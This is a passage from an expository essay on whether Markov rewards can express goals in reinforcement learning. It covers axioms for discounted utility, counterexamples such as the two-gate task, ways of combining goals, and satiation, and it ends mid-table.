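Putting t first multiplies the difference in value between any two continuations by γ(t), which depends only on t. Suppose t is an hour in a waiting room, A is a holiday and B is a dull day. A person is offered two coin tosses. The first gives her either the wait and then the holiday, or the dull day at once. The second gives her either the wait and then the dull day, or the holiday at once. If γ(t) = 1, she is indifferent between the tosses, because the chance of waiting is the same in both and she doesn't mind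 which day the wait delays. If γ(t) = 0.9, she prefers the second toss when the coin is fair, and is indifferent only when the coin used in both tosses favours the outcome with the wait by 10 to 9.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is a reward that depends only on the transition. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same for every transition, this is the ordinary return.

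The first four axioms guarantee that u exists, and we can shift it so that u(ε) = 0. We define r(t) as the utility of t alone. If we substitute an arbitrary history h for A and the empty history ε for B, the shorter version of the axiom becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which rearranges to the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t) and leaves γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], as temporal γ-indifference requires. The other four axioms hold because the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes.

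To see how much the theorem commits someone to, suppose only two transitions are possible, a and b. She is indifferent between a for certain and an even chance of b or nothing, so if u(a) = 1, then u(b) = 2. She is also indifferent between b for certain and a 5/7 chance of a followed by b, with nothing otherwise. This gives a-then-b a utility of 2 ÷ 5/7 = 2.8. The formula now determines γ(a):

2.8 = 1 + γ(a) × 2, so γ(a) = 0.9.

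These answers do little to test the axiom, since γ(a) would have come out between 0 and 1 for any utility of a-then-b from 1 to 3. The longer history a, a, b does test it, because the formula now gives that history a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. She should therefore be indifferent between a-then-b for certain and a roughly 80 per cent chance (2.8/3.52) of a, a, b with nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent only when the chance is 90 per cent, the longer history has a utility of only 3.11, and no Markov reward on these transitions fits her preferences under any choice of γ(a) and γ(b). She may still satisfy the first four axioms, in which case the history-based reward fits her preferences perfectly.

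When the axioms hold, the formula has so few free numbers that a few comparisons are enough to recover them all. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that ranks each transition taken once and taken twice in a row. With ten possible transitions, it needs about twenty short histories rather than billions of long ones.

The theorem concerns histories, but the reward hypothesis is about choosing policies, so Bowling and colleagues also need a rule for ranking policies by the histories they produce. Under their rule, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its histories are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this rule as natural but as one choice among several. It can leave two policies unranked even when all five axioms hold. For example, if γ is always 1, and one policy's running total of rewards alternates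 forever between 1 and −1 while another's stays at 0, there is no step after which either policy is always at least as good as the other.

Bowling and colleagues establish when the reward hypothesis holds, as they interpret it, but no proof can show whether human goals meet those conditions. They acknowledge the many experiments in which people's choices break the classical axioms, and reply that having a goal differs from behaving well in pursuit of it. That distinction is fair, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win. But it also removes the most obvious evidence about whether someone's goals satisfy the axioms, because any choice that breaks them might be a blunder.

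### Koopmans, Sobel, Pitis, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh

The idea behind the fifth axiom comes from economics. Samuelson had assumed a discounted sum of utilities. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, instead derived properties of such preferences from postulates. He considered plans for consumption over an infinite future, with no element of chance. His central postulate was stationarity: if two plans have the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else forward doesn't change which plan is better. Together with continuity and the requirement that the first period matters, stationarity implies impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, for broad classes of plans.

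Stationarity alone yields a rule that computes a plan's utility from the utility of the first period and the utility of the remaining periods, but the rule need not be addition. To obtain a discounted sum, Koopmans also assumed that a person's trade-off between today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what she will consume from the third period onwards. This assumption also forces γ to be constant. If today's consumption could change γ, it would change the weight of everything from the third period on, and the trade-off would then depend on what those periods contained.

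According to *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019), Bleichrodt and colleagues later corrected Koopmans's paper, whose postulates unintentionally required utility to be bounded. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) derives a constant discount factor for a finite number of periods by adding stationarity and impatience to more basic axioms. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) allows small departures from stationarity, with less tolerance at longer delays, and still derives constant discounting, with weights of exactly γᵗ. But economists mostly adopted additive utility for its mathematical simplicity, and Becker and Boyd write in a survey of the subject that researchers pushed its economic plausibility aside.

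Koopmans's plans don't include chance or actions with uncertain results. Matthew Sobel moved closer to reinforcement learning in 1975 with what he called ordinal dynamic programming. He started with a preference ordering over policies instead of rewards, and studied which properties of the ordering let a planner improve a policy step by step. His axioms included a form of dynamic consistency, which rules out preferring one of two plans before a step and the other after it.

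Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, built on Sobel's axioms and the four classical ones. He ranks prospects, each made up of a state and a policy for acting from then on. He assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier history, and he adds three axioms. First, actions that a policy would never get to take do not affect its worth. Second, preferences between plans are the same just before and just after an action. Third, a policy's utility is the limit, as n grows, of the utility of following it for n steps and then switching to some other policy. The result is a reward R(s,a) and a discount factor that can vary with the state and the action.

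Pitis shows with an example why he wants the discount factor to vary. A walker follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path, and may jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The other utilities are:

| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Middle once, then low forever | 80 |
| Middle twice, then low forever | 70 |
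| High once, middle once, then low forever | 70 |
| High twice, middle once, then low forever | 60 |

Suppose a Markov reward with one constant γ produces these four utilities. Another step on the middle path must then earn 70 − 80γ, and another step on the high path must earn 60 − 70γ. Dividing each by 1 − γ gives the value of staying on that path forever. The difference between the two values is (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10, so the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path at every γ below 1, whereas under the walker's stated utilities it is worth 50 less.

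A varying discount factor solves the problem. If another step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, staying there forever is worth 25/(1−0.5) = 50. One extra high step before the 70-point route is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. Another step on the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* also proves that there is always a reward with a constant γ that gives the best policy its correct utility from every state. That reward may rank inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters if an agent never finds the best one.

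Pitis allows discount factors above 1, provided that the weight on later rewards goes to zero in the long run. Earlier theorists had excluded such factors because repeating the same transition would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, and that nobody needs a preference about, for example, a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues consider impossible histories, but only finite ones, and they restrict γ(t) to between 0 and 1.

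Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced Pitis's three extra axioms with one, memorylessness. It requires that A ≿ B if and only if t·A ≿ t·B whenever both lotteries can follow the transition t, so putting the same transition before both lotteries never changes the preference. Together with the classical axioms, memorylessness gives each transition a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on the utility of what follows. As a function of A, u(t·A) ranks lotteries exactly as u(A) does. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A).

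Memorylessness is close to temporal γ-indifference but not the same. Bowling and colleagues state that the two are equivalent if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at 0. A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode and gives no weight to anything after it, so a person who prefers A to B would be indifferent between t·A and t·B.

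Even when a preference is memoryless, two good steps together can be worth less than two poor ones. Suppose a good first step has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, which scales the value of what follows, and a poor first step has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. A good second step is worth 5 and a poor one 4. Two good steps then come to 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, and two poor steps to 1 + 4 = 5. To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness into an axiom called additivity, which lets us optimise each part of a history separately. Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, makes utility depend only on the first and last states. It suits tennis, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where the performance itself is judged.

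| Source | What the preferences rank | Condition on time | What follows a first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmans | Infinite consumption plans without chance | Stationarity and separate periods | Later utility times one constant γ |
| Pitis | A state with a policy | Dynamic consistency | Later utility times a factor that may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite histories | Memorylessness | Later utility times any positive factor |
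| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite histories | Additivity | Later utility, unchanged |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Later utility times a factor from 0 to 1 |

Later papers have adapted the axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) requires the same discount factor for every transition, which restores the constant discount used in most learning programs. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. An agent may then value acting unpredictably for its own sake without violating the axiom.

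A variable discount factor also complicates the claim that one number per step is enough, since each transition has both a reward and a factor. Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier factors before passing it on, so the agent receives one number per step and only has to add them up. But that number depends on the past: if the walker has taken three steps on the high path, the designer must multiply the next reward by 0.5³, or 0.125. The designer therefore has to keep track of this product, but not the whole history.

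### Must a rational person be able to compare everything?

Many philosophers and some economists reject completeness. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that it demands too much of people. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. There may likewise be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast.

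A person can have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Suppose someone prefers neither a career in law nor one in music. If she were indifferent, raising the lawyer's salary by 1,000 a year should make her prefer law. Often it doesn't, even though she would rather be a lawyer with the extra 1,000 than without it. In that case she isn't indifferent between law and music, so her preferences violate completeness.

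Two defences of completeness are not very convincing. One is that she has a preference but doesn't know what it is, and the other is that her eventual choice will reveal what she prefers. But she might choose differently tomorrow without having changed her mind about anything. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a stronger defence in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), arguing that incomplete preferences expose people to losses. Someone with the better-paid legal job may swap it for the job in music, since she doesn't prefer either. For the same reason, she may then swap the music job for the legal job without the extra 1,000. Both swaps are permissible, but together they leave her with a job she likes less than the one she started with.

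She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. This sensible rule seems to show that incomplete preferences need not be irrational. But it makes her choice depend on the jobs she has turned down as well as the current offer, so a Markov policy can't follow it unless the state includes her earlier options.

Aumann proved that without completeness, but under the remaining conditions, a utility function can still give the higher number to whichever of two lotteries a person prefers. But a higher number no longer means that she has a preference. If Alice has no view about how a scuffed wall compares with a dropped fork, any reward function she writes for Bob will still imply a comparison, and Bob will act on it.

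Continuity has its critics too, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for goals in strict order of priority, which violate it.

### May the past change what is better now?

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* calls stationarity the "most debatable" of Koopmans's postulates. Temporal γ-indifference is open to similar doubts. It requires that a common beginning never reverse a preference, though it doesn't require anyone to care less about the future, since γ can be 1.

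People often say they would take 100 today over 110 tomorrow, but 110 in 101 days over 100 in 100 days. Delaying both payments by 100 uneventful days reverses their preference. The theorem rules out this reversal because each uneventful day multiplies the difference between the options by the same nonnegative factor. Defenders of the axiom can point out that such a person is likely to change her plans, deciding to wait for the 110 but taking the 100 when the hundredth day arrives.

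To derive the fifth axiom from consistency, we must also assume that she ranks possible futures in the same way whatever has happened before, and critics of the axiom reject that assumption. She changes her plan only if, on day 100, she ranks her options as though the first 99 days had never happened. If she keeps her original preferences over whole histories, she still prefers the 110 and waits for it. Bowling and colleagues show that independence already guarantees this kind of consistency. They call it sequential consistency, which means that the best way to continue a history doesn't change once that history has become certain. A person can therefore violate the fifth axiom without ever abandoning a plan.

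A diner prefers lentils after fish and fish after lentils. Under the theorem, the first preference requires u(lentils) > u(fish) and the second requires u(fish) > u(lentils), so no reward or discount factor fits both. Yet her taste for variety doesn't look irrational. The same reasoning applies to a parent who gives each child a turn, and to anyone who cares about keeping promises. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives the examples of preferences that change with a person's wealth or habits.

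Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. They find it reasonable that a state containing everything we need to predict the future should also contain everything we need to compare futures. But a state that lets us predict the future may not contain enough information to evaluate it, as with the coordinates on the grid.

The best reply is to add the missing information to the state, as with the berry bush. Once the state includes last night's dish, the diner satisfies the axiom. Pitis's general method treats two histories that end in the same state as one enlarged state if the person would rank all future policies the same way after either. Preferences over the enlarged states no longer depend on the past.

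This reply works for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, which is also its weakness. If the state may include the whole history, the fifth axiom rules out no further preferences, and the Markov reward is the same as the trivial history-based reward. The axiom restricts preferences only if the description of the state is fixed in advance, or at least limited in size.

Haskell works out how much memory a given set of preferences needs when decisions have a fixed last period. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every common plan for the future, and remain equivalent after any common next step. This is stricter than Pitis's test, which compares only rankings. Haskell proves that, under his axioms, no smaller memory allows a person to evaluate her plans one step at a time, although the rule that combines the present with the future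 need not be a sum. Merging histories can reduce the memory needed by a lot or not at all. On Pitis's test, a diner who only dislikes repeating last night's dish needs to remember one dish. But Pitis warns that his method can produce infinitely many enlarged states from a finite number of original ones.

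## Proofs about combinations of states, choices and goals

Abel and colleagues claim that Markov rewards help people reason about combinations of states of affairs, but they don't define "combination". It could mean several features of one state, such as a painting in a room and a person looking at it. It could also mean the choices a policy makes in different states, or several goals an agent pursues together. Markov rewards can easily express combinations of features, but they cannot express some combinations of choices. Whether they can express a combination of goals depends on how the designer combines them.

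### Features of a single state

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the worth of a whole can differ from the sum of the worths of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and awareness by itself each have little worth, but that awareness of beauty has a great deal.

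A Markov reward can give a combination a value other than the sum of its parts. Suppose the state of a room records whether it contains a painting and whether it contains a visitor. An empty room has a reward of 0, a painting alone 1, a visitor alone 2, and the two together 10. The reward function is a table with one entry for each full state, so the designer can enter 10 whatever the other entries are.

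This fails only if the reward has to be a sum over features, with a fixed amount for the painting and a fixed amount for the visitor. Any such sum satisfies

R(both) + R(neither) = R(painting alone) + R(visitor alone),

but here the left side is 10 and the right side is 3. Designers often use sums anyway, because they need far fewer numbers. Twenty yes-or-no features produce 1,048,576 states, but a sum over the features needs only 21 numbers, including a constant. Adding "painting and visitor together" as a feature of its own fixes the example at the cost of one more number.

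Philosophers disagree about where the extra worth lies. Moore held that a part has the same intrinsic worth in every whole, so the extra 7 belongs to the whole. Jonathan Dancy holds that a part's worth can change with its surroundings, so the painting itself may be worth more when someone is looking at it. A reward of 10 is compatible with both views.

Moore also suggested that wickedness together with painful punishment may be less bad than wickedness alone. If the punishment comes later, the Markov state has to record the offence. Otherwise, the same pain will have the same reward whether or not the person deserved it.

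### Three ways to define a task

To ask whether Alice can convey every task to Bob through a Markov reward, we first have to say what a task is. Naming the best policy leaves a lot out. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which one cell is a goal and another is on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal quickly, it doesn't say whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. They therefore consider three richer definitions:

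- A set of acceptable policies lists the policies that would satisfy Alice, and all others are bad. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every bad policy has a lower value.
- A policy ordering ranks policies, for example as great, good or to be avoided, and may leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses it if the values from the start state agree with every comparison Alice has made.
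- A trajectory ordering ranks courses of events of a fixed length, each written as a list of states and actions. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, a subgoal in under twenty. A reward expresses the ordering if the returns agree with it.

Abel and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that γ is fixed in advance, and that each policy chooses one definite action in each state. They prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. The same example works for all three.

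### Exactly one open gate

The example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, a caretaker robot walks back and forth forever between a left gate and a right gate, starting at the left one. At each gate, it either locks the gate (action 1) or leaves it open (action 2). Alice wants exactly one gate open, so that visitors can get in but nobody can take a shortcut through the grounds. The state records only which gate the robot is at.

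The policy π12 locks the left gate and opens the right one, and the other policies are named in the same way. The acceptable policies are π12 and π21, and the bad ones are π11 and π22.

The robot alternates between the gates whatever it does, so at γ = 0.9 their discounted visit counts are the 5.263 and 4.737 found earlier for two alternating states. With these weights, the values of the acceptable policies are

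V(π12) = 5.263 R(left, lock) + 4.737 R(right, open)

V(π21) = 5.263 R(left, open) + 4.737 R(right, lock).

Their sum contains all four rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its gate. The values of the two bad policies add up to the same four terms, so under every Markov reward

V(π12) + V(π21) = V(π11) + V(π22).

If both acceptable policies were better than both bad ones, the left side would be larger. No Markov reward can therefore express the task. For example, suppose the robot receives 1 for locking a gate and 0 for leaving it open:

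| Policy | Left gate | Right gate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | Locked | Locked | 10 |
| π12 | Locked | Open | 5.263 |
| π21 | Open | Locked | 4.737 |
| π22 | Open | Open | 0 |

Both pairs add up to 10. Increasing the reward for opening the right gate would help π12, but it would help π22 by the same amount.

The same proof covers a policy ordering that puts π12 and π21 above the other two. It also covers a trajectory ordering over the first two steps, with weights of 1 and 0.9 instead of 5.263 and 4.737.

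The equation has the same form as the one for the painting and the visitor. In that example, the designer could avoid the equation by giving the whole state its own reward, but here no state describes what happens at both gates. The only way to combine the two choices is to add their rewards. As with the diner, a Markov reward could express the preference if the state included the previous choice.

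Alice can still get one gate open and one locked. If she gives a reward of 1 for locking the left gate and 1 for opening the right gate, π12 has a value of 10 and is the only optimal policy. But she can't leave the choice between π12 and π21 to Bob. Leaving it to him would be useful if he might discover that one of the locks sticks.

### Other environments and discount factors

The equation holds because the robot's actions don't affect where it goes. If leaving a gate open also made the robot stay there longer, different policies would have different visit counts and the two sums could differ. Abel and colleagues state that the task is still inexpressible for every transition rule and every γ, but they don't give a detailed proof. One can be completed using a step from the proof behind one of their algorithms.

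The step relies on a standard fact about improving policies. If a policy is suboptimal from at least one state, then there is some state where changing only the action taken there raises the policy's value in that state without lowering its value in any other state.

Suppose some reward makes π12 and π21 better than the other two policies, π11 and π22. Changing π12 in one state gives one of those worse policies. If π12 could be improved, one of them would be at least as good as π12 from the start state, contradicting the assumption. So π12 is optimal from every state, and by the same reasoning so is π21.

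But π12 locks the left gate and π21 opens it, so both actions must be best at the left gate, and the same is true at the right gate. A policy that always takes a best action is itself a best policy, so π11 and π22 are as good as the acceptable policies. This again contradicts the assumption, so no such reward exists.

The proof works for any transition rule, including random ones, and for any γ below 1. It also extends to larger environments. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid on which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. With nine cells and four directions, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies, and four of them are acceptable. Changing any of the four in one cell gives an unacceptable policy, so a reward that ranked all four above the rest would have to make each of them optimal. Every direction would then be optimal in every cell, so all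 262,144 policies would be equally good.

More generally, a Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if we can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through a bad policy. The gate task fails this test because π12 and π21 differ at both gates.

A set of policies can pass the test and still be inexpressible. Suppose the robot visits three gates in a fixed cycle and the acceptable policies are π111, π112, π122 and π222. Each differs from the next at only one gate, so the set passes the test. But V(π111) + V(π222) = V(π121) + V(π212), and the two policies on the right are bad, so the set is inexpressible.

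### States that the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues also describe a less troubling inexpressible task. It again has two states and two actions, but the agent starts in the left state and neither action takes it to the right one. Alice accepts only π21. The policy π22 differs from π21 only in the right state, which the agent never visits, so the two policies have the same value under every Markov reward.

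The task is inexpressible by the definition, yet the two policies never lead to different behavior. Alice would lose nothing by accepting π22 as well. A reward of 1 for taking action 2 in the left state would then express the task, giving both policies a value of 10 and the other two a value of 0. One of Pitis's axioms rules out preferring one policy to another when they never lead to different behavior.

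Alice might still care what the agent would do in the right state, as an airline cares what its pilots would do if an engine failed. But engines sometimes fail, so the engine-failure state has a positive visit count, and a reward can distinguish good responses from bad ones. Similarly, the unreachable case is no longer a counterexample if the agent sometimes starts in the right state. The gate task remains inexpressible wherever the robot starts, because the improvement step never lowers a policy's value from any state.

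### Equally good or good enough

Requiring all acceptable policies to have exactly the same value rules out some simple tasks. Suppose Alice wants at least one gate locked, so π11, π12 and π21 are acceptable and only π22 is bad. If π11 and π12 have equal values, locking and opening must earn the same reward at the right gate. If π11 and π21 also have equal values, the same is true at the left gate. But then π22 has the same value as the other three.

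Abel and colleagues therefore also consider a looser condition, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is within some margin ε of the best and every bad policy is worse than all of them. Under this condition, a reward of 1 for locking a gate expresses the task. The acceptable policies have values of 10, 5.263 and 4.737, and the bad policy has a value of 0. The lowest acceptable value is 5.263 below the highest, so a margin of 5.263 is enough.

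In the two-gate example, the four policies form 15 possible nonempty sets of acceptable policies. Under the strict condition, Markov rewards can express nine of them: the four single policies, the four pairs that agree about one gate, and the set of all four. The looser condition adds the four sets of three. Neither condition allows {π12, π21} or its opposite, {π11, π22}, in which the gates must be both locked or both open. The looser condition doesn't help with these two because the proof requires only that both acceptable policies are better than both bad ones.

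The looser condition expresses less of what Alice means. She has no preference among the three ways to lock at least one gate, but Bob maximises reward, so he will try to lock both. The condition is more useful if Bob may stop learning before he finds the best policy, since any policy with a value above 0 is acceptable.

### Adding goals together

Designers would like to build rewards for complicated goals from rewards for simple ones, and the obvious way is to add them. A fixed policy's value under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values under each. But when rewards are added, more of one goal can make up for less of the other, which is not always what people mean when they want both.

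*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) uses the example of a honey badger that has to take honey and flowers to a friend. Suppose one reward gives 1 for delivering honey and another gives 1 for delivering flowers, but the friend wants both or nothing. The sum of the rewards is 2 for both items and 1 for either alone, whereas a reward that matched the friend's preferences would be given only when both arrive.

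Suppose there is no discounting, and the badger can take either a safe path, which lets it deliver only the honey, or a risky path, which gives it a 40 per cent chance of delivering both items and a 60 per cent chance of delivering neither. If the rewards are added, the safe path is worth 1 and the risky path 0.8, but the safe path is worth nothing to the friend.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The badger will choose the risky path over honey alone only if flowers have more than 1.5 times the weight of honey. If there is also a safe path that delivers only flowers, the badger will choose the risky path over it only if honey has more than 1.5 times the weight of flowers. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions.

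Adding separate rewards for the two items fails, but a Markov reward can still express the goal if the state records what the badger is carrying. The reward is 1 when the badger reaches its friend with both items and 0 otherwise, just as the room had a special reward for containing both a painting and a visitor.

Taking the smaller of the two rewards would also work, since it is 1 when both items arrive and 0 when only one does. Abel and Ho point to an algebra of goals that Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues developed. It includes "and", "or" and "not", and uses the smaller reward for "and" and the larger for "or". It is designed for goals about the state in which a task ends, so it suits a badger that delivers everything at once.

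Combining behaviours instead of goals can give much worse results. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the same big cheese and a small pink one in another. The small cheeses are on opposite sides of the direct route to the big one. If we average the rat's best paths for the two situations, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. It would collect all three if we combined the goals first and then planned a path.

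The example averages two behaviours. Adding the two reward functions has a different flaw, because it counts the big cheese twice. Suppose the big cheese is worth 10, each small one is worth 3, and a cheese eaten n steps from now counts for 0.9ⁿ of its worth. If the rat goes directly to the big cheese, it eats it at step 4. If it goes to one small cheese first, it eats that at step 2 and the big one at step 5. If it goes to both small ones first, it eats them at steps 2 and 5 and the big one at step 8.

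| Route | Big cheese counted once | Big cheese counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the big cheese | 6.56 | 13.12 |
| Past one small cheese | 8.33 | 14.24 |
| Past both small cheeses | 8.51 | 12.81 |

The rat delays the big cheese to collect both small ones if the big cheese is counted once. When it is counted twice, the rat delays it for only one, and so skips a small cheese that it would have collected under one of the original goals.

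Ringstrom and Schrater argue more broadly that maximising reward itself makes it harder to combine goals. They want an agent to solve each part of a problem separately, such as fetching honey or finding the key to a mountain pass, and then reuse the solutions in new plans. But the values of the parts generally don't add up to the value of the whole. If honey is five steps away, flowers are five steps further on, and each gives a reward of 1, then with a discount factor of 0.9 each leg has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.590, on its own. These values sum to 1.181, but the whole trip is worth 0.590 + 0.349 = 0.939 because the second leg starts five steps later.

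We could correct the sum if we knew how long each leg took, but a value combines time and probability in one number. A 59 per cent chance of getting honey immediately has almost the same value as certain honey in five steps. A badger that must drink within eight steps needs to know which of the two it has.

Ringstrom and Schrater therefore drop rewards. For each partial plan, they record the probability of ending in each state at each time, and keep success separate from failure. They can then chain two plans by summing over every state and time at which the first might end. In their full example, the badger also has to fetch a key and drink from a lake, and the best sequence they show succeeds with a probability of 0.3. The record also shows how the remaining 0.7 probability of failure is spread over places and times.

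They argue against reward because nobody knows how to divide a large problem of this kind into parts whose values add up correctly, but this doesn't prove that it is impossible. They acknowledge an exception when nothing happens by chance and every step carries the same penalty, because values are then path lengths, which do add up. The difficulty also lies in computing the values rather than expressing them. A value function over every combination of location, cargo and thirst would handle the badger's timing correctly, but it could be far too large to calculate. Their own method has a similar weakness, since the search for a good sequence of plans can grow exponentially.

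### What counts as a task?

How serious the gate result is depends on whether a task should be a set of policies at all. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one policy that chooses a definite action in each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. One such reward is 1 for every action that the policy would take and 0 for every other action. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and the chosen policy earns 1 at every step. (Policies that differ from it only in unreachable states will be equally good.)

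The limit therefore appears only when Alice wants to say more than which policy is best. Skalse and Abate think she usually needs to say more. In robotics, for example, a learning program rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that the program might produce. This is why they mainly define a task as an ordering of all policies.

They also object that Abel and colleagues offer only counterexamples, without general conditions for when a task is expressible. The objection is a little harsh, because Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that tests whether any given task in a finite environment is expressible, though this doesn't explain what the inexpressible tasks have in common.

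A reward for each correct action is not much use to Alice, who must already know what Bob should do in every state before she can design it. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behavior for a similar reason. They cite the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the goal is already a policy, the only computation left is to carry it out or write it in another form. They also find the unreachable case an unsatisfying result of this approach, because the agent could achieve its goal only through outcomes that cannot occur.

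An example from Abel and colleagues strengthens this objection. Two environments have the same two states and two actions. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. An agent that takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2 therefore settles in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second. Abel and colleagues use the example to show that no single reward based only on the state can express this policy as a task in both environments. But the policy has opposite results in the two environments, so it is hard to see what single goal it could serve in both.

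Bowling and colleagues instead use preferences between histories. These preferences don't depend on the environment, which only determines which histories can happen. This removes the unreachable case, because it no longer matters what a policy would do in a state that appears in none of its histories.

It doesn't remove the gate task. Once the left gate has been locked, Alice wants the robot to open the right one, but once the left gate has been opened, she wants it to lock the right one. These preferences violate temporal γ-indifference, as does the diner's taste for variety. The trajectory orderings that Abel and colleagues consider also rank histories, so the objection to behavioral goals doesn't apply to that part of their theorem.

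Abel and colleagues treat reward as a way to convey a task rather than define it. Abel and Ho extend this idea by comparing reward to language, where two reward functions mean the same thing if they convey the same preference between policies. In these terms, the gate task is a meaning that no Markov reward can express.

Abel and Ho also restate the 2021 theorem informally, writing that every finite process has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem is only that some finite processes have such a set. The stronger version is false for a process with one state, where a policy is a single action, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for every other action expresses any set Alice might choose.

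With at least two states and two actions, however, the stronger version is true. In the proof, only two policies are acceptable, and they can be any two that differ in exactly two states. Changing either policy in one state gives a bad policy, so the improvement argument applies as it did to the gates. Abel and colleagues suggested in 2021 that such examples "likely exist" for any number of states and actions above one, and this argument confirms it.

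## Proofs and constructions about repetition, order and memory

The caretaker robot's task failed because the reward at one gate couldn't depend on what the robot had done at the other. Repetition causes a similar difficulty at a single gate. A Markov reward is the same for every visit to a state, however often the agent has been there, and only the discount factor changes how much each visit adds to the total. If each visit has a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, three visits in a row add 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

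Discounting reduces the value of each visit in this series according to when it happens, not how many visits came before it, so it only resembles satiation, in which a pleasure fades as someone repeats it. If the same three visits come ten steps apart, they add only 1 + 0.349 + 0.122 = 1.47, although a person who tires of something usually enjoys it more after a break. Discounting also treats new and old pleasures alike. At the third step, a third visit to the same café adds 0.81, and so does a first visit to an equally good café next door, although a person tired of the first café would switch.

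### The second ice cream

Temporal γ-indifference, the axiom about putting one event before two different futures, allows the discount factor to differ between events. So perhaps eating an ice cream could have a factor that makes the next ice cream worth less.

Suppose someone doesn't mind waiting. One ice cream has a utility of 1 for her, and a second is half as good, so two in a row have a utility of 1.5. The formula that Bowling and colleagues derive from their axioms sets the utility of a history equal to the reward for its first event plus the utility of the rest multiplied by a factor γ that depends on that event. This gives 1.5 = 1 + γ(ice cream) × 1, so γ(ice cream) is 0.5. A third ice cream then adds 0.25, which seems reasonable.

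The factor gives the wrong utility when she does something else after the ice cream. Reading a book also has a utility of 1 for her, and an ice cream beforehand doesn't spoil it, so the two together should have a utility of 2. But a factor of 0.5 multiplies everything that follows, so they have only 1.5. A later visit to the dentist would also count as only half as bad.

A factor of 1 gives the book its full worth, but it also makes the second ice cream as good as the first. No other factor works either. At the start, she is indifferent between an ice cream and the book, but after one ice cream she prefers the book by 0.5. The axiom requires this later difference to equal the factor times the earlier one, which is zero.

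She can satisfy the axiom if the state records how many ice creams she has eaten. The first and second ice creams are then different events with rewards of 1 and 0.5. Both have a factor of 1, so the book keeps its full worth.

### Six patterns

Other patterns of repetition and order need different kinds of memory. In this table, the plain state records only where the agent is.

| Pattern | Can a Markov reward on the plain state express it? | What the state must also record |
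|---|---|---|
| The same worth every time | Yes | Nothing |
| Less worth each time | Not if there is anything else to do | The number of earlier visits |
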